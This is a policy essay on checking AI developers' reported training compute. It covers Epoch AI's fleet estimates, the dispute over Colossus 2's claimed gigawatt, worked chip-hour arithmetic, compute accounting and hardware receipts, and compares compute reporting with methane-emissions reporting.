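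Company filings often give compute in dollars. Anthropic's amended share prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). An analyst has to assume an hourly price to convert dollars into chip-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses $1.50 to $2.50 an hour per Nvidia H100 equivalent for Anthropic in 2024.

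Epoch AI combines these sources to estimate how much compute five large developers use. The figures below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
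| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time, as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch checked the last figure against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The spending implies 1.64 million H100 equivalents, the power 1.74 million, so the two agree. (Both probably originate with OpenAI, which makes this a test of consistency more than an independent measurement.)

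Anthropic's figure is less reliable. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several innocent explanations, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. Because the 1.4-gigawatt claim came from OpenAI, a rival, the mismatch doesn't contradict anything Anthropic said.

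Estimates for single models are much rougher. Epoch AI grades them "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. A "likely" estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^26, which includes both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. The gap in the US methane inventory, a factor of 1.5 to 2, would be within the error range of even a "confident" estimate. When a developer publishes a figure, Epoch enters it, so the database is not an independent check for those models.

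### The gigawatt at Colossus 2

The clearest case of outside evidence contradicting a developer concerns a data centre in Memphis. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, built by his company xAI (now SpaceXAI), was operational, and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later Epoch replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a republished Tom's Hardware story, puts the cooling at 350 megawatts.

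SpaceX later published lower figures in the prospectus for its share sale, which described a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now lists 239 megawatts of IT power for 13 January, which is the prospectus figure plus the 14% that Epoch usually adds for other computing equipment. Adding another 40% for cooling and losses brings the site to about 335 megawatts, a third of what Musk had claimed. Epoch estimates that the site came close to a gigawatt only in June.

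The satellite evidence held up, but the case is a weak precedent for metered training compute. Musk's figure was too high, whereas a developer trying to avoid being covered by a law would report one that is too low. His figure also described a site's power, not the operations in a training run, and no AI law imposed a duty based on it. The better figure came from a securities filing, where false statements can be very expensive. Nothing suggests that SpaceX disclosed it because of Epoch's reply.

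Outside estimates also rely on what companies say. Epoch AI dates one expansion at the older Colossus 1 site nearby partly by statements from Musk and the company, so its estimate could be wrong if those statements were.

Another mismatch, at Colossus 1, involved electricity supply. The site's original permit covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the EPA found xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law. Regulators could enforce air pollution rules on the turbines, but they had no comparable rule for the chips the turbines powered.

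### What a 100-megawatt site can prove

An invented case shows how far this kind of evidence reaches. Satellite images and permits indicate that a site draws 100 megawatts. Its owner says it trained one model there over 90 days, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site holds about 71,000 chips. If each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second and achieves 40% of it, the site could have done

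71,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is nearly four times the declared figure and more than twice California's threshold. The other 1.6 × 10^26 may have gone into answering customers, running experiments or training other models, or the chips may have been idle for part of the time, so the gap doesn't show that the developer is hiding something.

The 2.2 × 10^26 limit is also uncertain. It could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.9 × 10^26 if the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction and utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the range Epoch considers typical.

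An upper limit can only refute a claim that is too high. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 7,100 chips, which even at full speed could do only 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a claim of 6 × 10^25 would be impossible. Epoch's reply to Musk worked the same way. But a regulator with a threshold has to worry about claims that are too low, which an upper limit can't refute.

The ceiling on a whole company's compute is too high to rule out much. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, a hundred times California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The two ends of Epoch's interval for OpenAI differ by more than 900,000 chips, enough to complete over fifty runs of 10^26 FLOP in the same period.

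Colossus 2 shows the same difficulty in practice. SpaceX says in its prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026) that it is training its Grok 5 model there while selling Anthropic capacity at the two Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2 but doesn't say how much each uses. Crediting the whole site to Grok 5 would overstate that model's compute, perhaps by a lot.

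### Accounting for the rest

To test a low compute claim, someone has to find out what the remaining chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The operator declares everything its chips did, an inspector verifies the declarations, and both check that the capacity left over is too small for a forbidden run.

In the invented case, 71,000 chips working for 90 days provide about 154 million chip-hours. The declared model used about 42 million at 40% utilisation, which leaves 112 million. To pass 10^26 FLOP, the model would have needed another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 28 million chip-hours. To rule that out, the developer has to show that 84 million of the remaining chip-hours, or three-quarters of them, went to other work. That share rises if hidden work could run above 40% utilisation.

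An honest operator can still fail such a test because of recomputation. In the same paper's example, an operator declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25, so an inspector who counted operations would find a third of the work unexplained. Similarly, when an aircraft measures more methane than an operator's inventory lists, the gap may have an ordinary cause.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware issue a receipt for each job. The receipts would show the type of work done without revealing the model or its data, and together they would have to add up to the data centre's capacity. Both schemes depend on records from inside the building, because a satellite can supply the total but breaking it down by type of work requires access.

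### Where compute looks like methane

Proposals for verifying AI compute draw mainly on precedents from arms control. Applying the methane record to compute is an inference that goes beyond those proposals.

Compute reporting resembles methane reporting in that a developer files a figure based on its own assumptions, and no independent verifier has to approve it. A developer near a threshold has a reason to choose whichever of two defensible assumptions gives the lower figure. American oil companies underreported the methane from their tanks under much the same conditions.

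A remedy like the one used for methane would also suit data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a check similar to the site-level one at the UN partnership's Level 5. Power meters or other sensors would give a total for the site, and the operator's declared uses would have to account for approximately all of it. If the result were ambiguous, the inspector would first ask for clarification and then investigate that site more closely. The burden of an investigation would give operators a reason to keep careful records.

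Metering chip-hours should also cost much less than surveying gas wells because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the industry already bills by the chip-hour.

Trade could help too, though probably not through the customers of AI companies. Gas buyers care about methane because it counts against their own climate targets, but a firm that pays for a chatbot has little reason to ask how many operations went into training it. Governments have more leverage, and the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe. Responsibility is also easier to trace for a model, which usually has one developer, than for a gas cargo that mixes output from thousands of wells.

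Chip exports offer a second way to bring about metering. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use its chips, it might replace broad bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. A government could go further and make metering a condition of sale. Foreign data centres might well accept a meter to get chips they couldn't otherwise buy.

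### Where the comparison fails

Companies such as Cheniere learned something new about their emissions from methane surveys, whereas a developer already has logs of its compute use. If an outsider proved the developer's figure wrong, the likely explanations would be a different counting rule, a careless estimate or a deliberate falsehood, and the developer could settle the matter by opening its records. Outsiders have no right to inspect those records, so a contradiction would be more a reason to require disclosure or impose a fine than to install new instruments.

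Outside measurements are unlikely to contradict compute claims, for physical reasons. Methane drifts off the site, where a van on a public road or a satellite can measure it. Computation leaves only heat and an electricity bill, and from outside, the heat from training a model looks much the same as the heat from running one. Researchers in California's San Joaquin Valley faced a partly similar problem when they measured the total methane but had to divide it between cattle and oil wells. Unlike outside observers of computation, they had separate estimates of what the cattle emit.

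Developers also have less incentive to underreport compute. Under the American methane charge, an operator would have saved money on each tonne above its allowance that it left out of its report. A compute threshold gives only developers near it a reason to underreport. California's law would still cover a developer that used 4 × 10^26 FLOP but reported 2 × 10^26, so the lower figure would not reduce its obligations.

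Methane harms the climate directly, while training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Baker and colleagues note that a given AI capability takes less compute to achieve over time. The public might therefore care little about a misreported FLOP count unless the model had also done something alarming.

### Secrecy, and the case for checking anyway

Developers publish totals when it suits them. OpenAI disclosed its gigawatts and SpaceX gave its investors chip counts, and both companies gain from looking large. How they divide their compute among models and customers is more sensitive. In the passage Willison quotes, SpaceX says it is a business strength that it can use capacity for its own AI and also sell some to others. Such a company could reasonably object that a public record of who used which chips would expose its customers' business and its own plans. A rival that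 knew how much compute went into a model and how well it performed could also work out how efficient the developer's methods were.

Baker and colleagues favour verification but warn that, if done carelessly, it could "compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation, and centralize information and power". Some of their safeguards come from nuclear inspections. Sensors would stay disconnected from the internet, inspectors would read them on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing beyond their stated function.

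They argue for accepting these intrusions because a government may refuse to limit its own AI development if it can't tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs. They describe six largely independent ways of checking, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. They treat satellite images and financial audits only as supplements because a determined cheat could get around them, but concede that a cheat could probably get around the technical methods today too. Accurate measurement might require one sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

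Much of that difficulty arises because they assume the opponent is a state whose chip designers, cloud companies and developers may all be colluding. They note that a verifier who trusts the chips' own counters does not need external sensors. A regulator that deals with an ordinary company on its own territory, and can question the cloud provider separately, has a far easier job than a treaty inspector.

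*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives outside evidence a larger role. Owners of large clusters would have to declare them. Officials would use chip sales records, satellite images and power data to search for undeclared clusters, and would inspect any site that used an anomalous amount of electricity. Outside evidence would help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but they would still have to go inside to learn what the chips were doing.

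Neither proposal relies on first catching a company in a false report. Baker and colleagues think that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or alarming test results could persuade rival governments to cooperate quickly. That fits the history of methane reporting, where the timing of government action depended more on money and politics than on outside contradiction of reported emissions. So compute metering could begin without any dispute over a developer's numbers.

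### When a contradiction might be enough

An outside contradiction would be most likely to lead to metered reporting if it concerned one model and came from a source that could see how the developer divided its compute. An insider is more likely to have that information than a satellite. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them who worked on the training run might notice that a declared total was far too low. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though automation may reduce the number of people who know. The evidence could also come from a cloud company's bills or from images of a site known to have been used only to train one model.

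The gap would also have to change which legal duties apply to the developer. Suppose a developer told the EU's AI Office that it had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and invoices later indicated 2 × 10^25. The difference would far exceed the 30% margin the Commission allows, and it would mean the developer had avoided the duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office can already demand information, so it would probably begin by asking for that developer's logs. In California, there would be no reported figure for the invoices to contradict.

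A single contradicted compute claim would more likely lead to a penalty than to a general rule. Metering for everyone becomes plausible if several developers turn out to have picked convenient assumptions, because the regulator could not then treat the problem as one company's dishonesty. The methane studies made the case for measurement by finding the same bias across thousands of sites. Only a handful of developers are near any compute threshold, so a pattern would take longer to appear, and the AI Office might have to look for it by requesting logs from a sample of companies.

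Developers would also need a way to comply without revealing secrets, such as an auditor who reads the logs under a duty of confidence and reports only the total. Otherwise, they could argue that metering exposes their methods to foreign competitors. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists used a similar argument to turn Congress away from regulation, warning that strict safety rules would hand America's lead in AI to China.

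If lawmakers did act, the outside evidence would probably influence what they required. Someone who had seen a site with four times the capacity its owner declared would want the owner to account for the whole site, not just provide the log of one training run.
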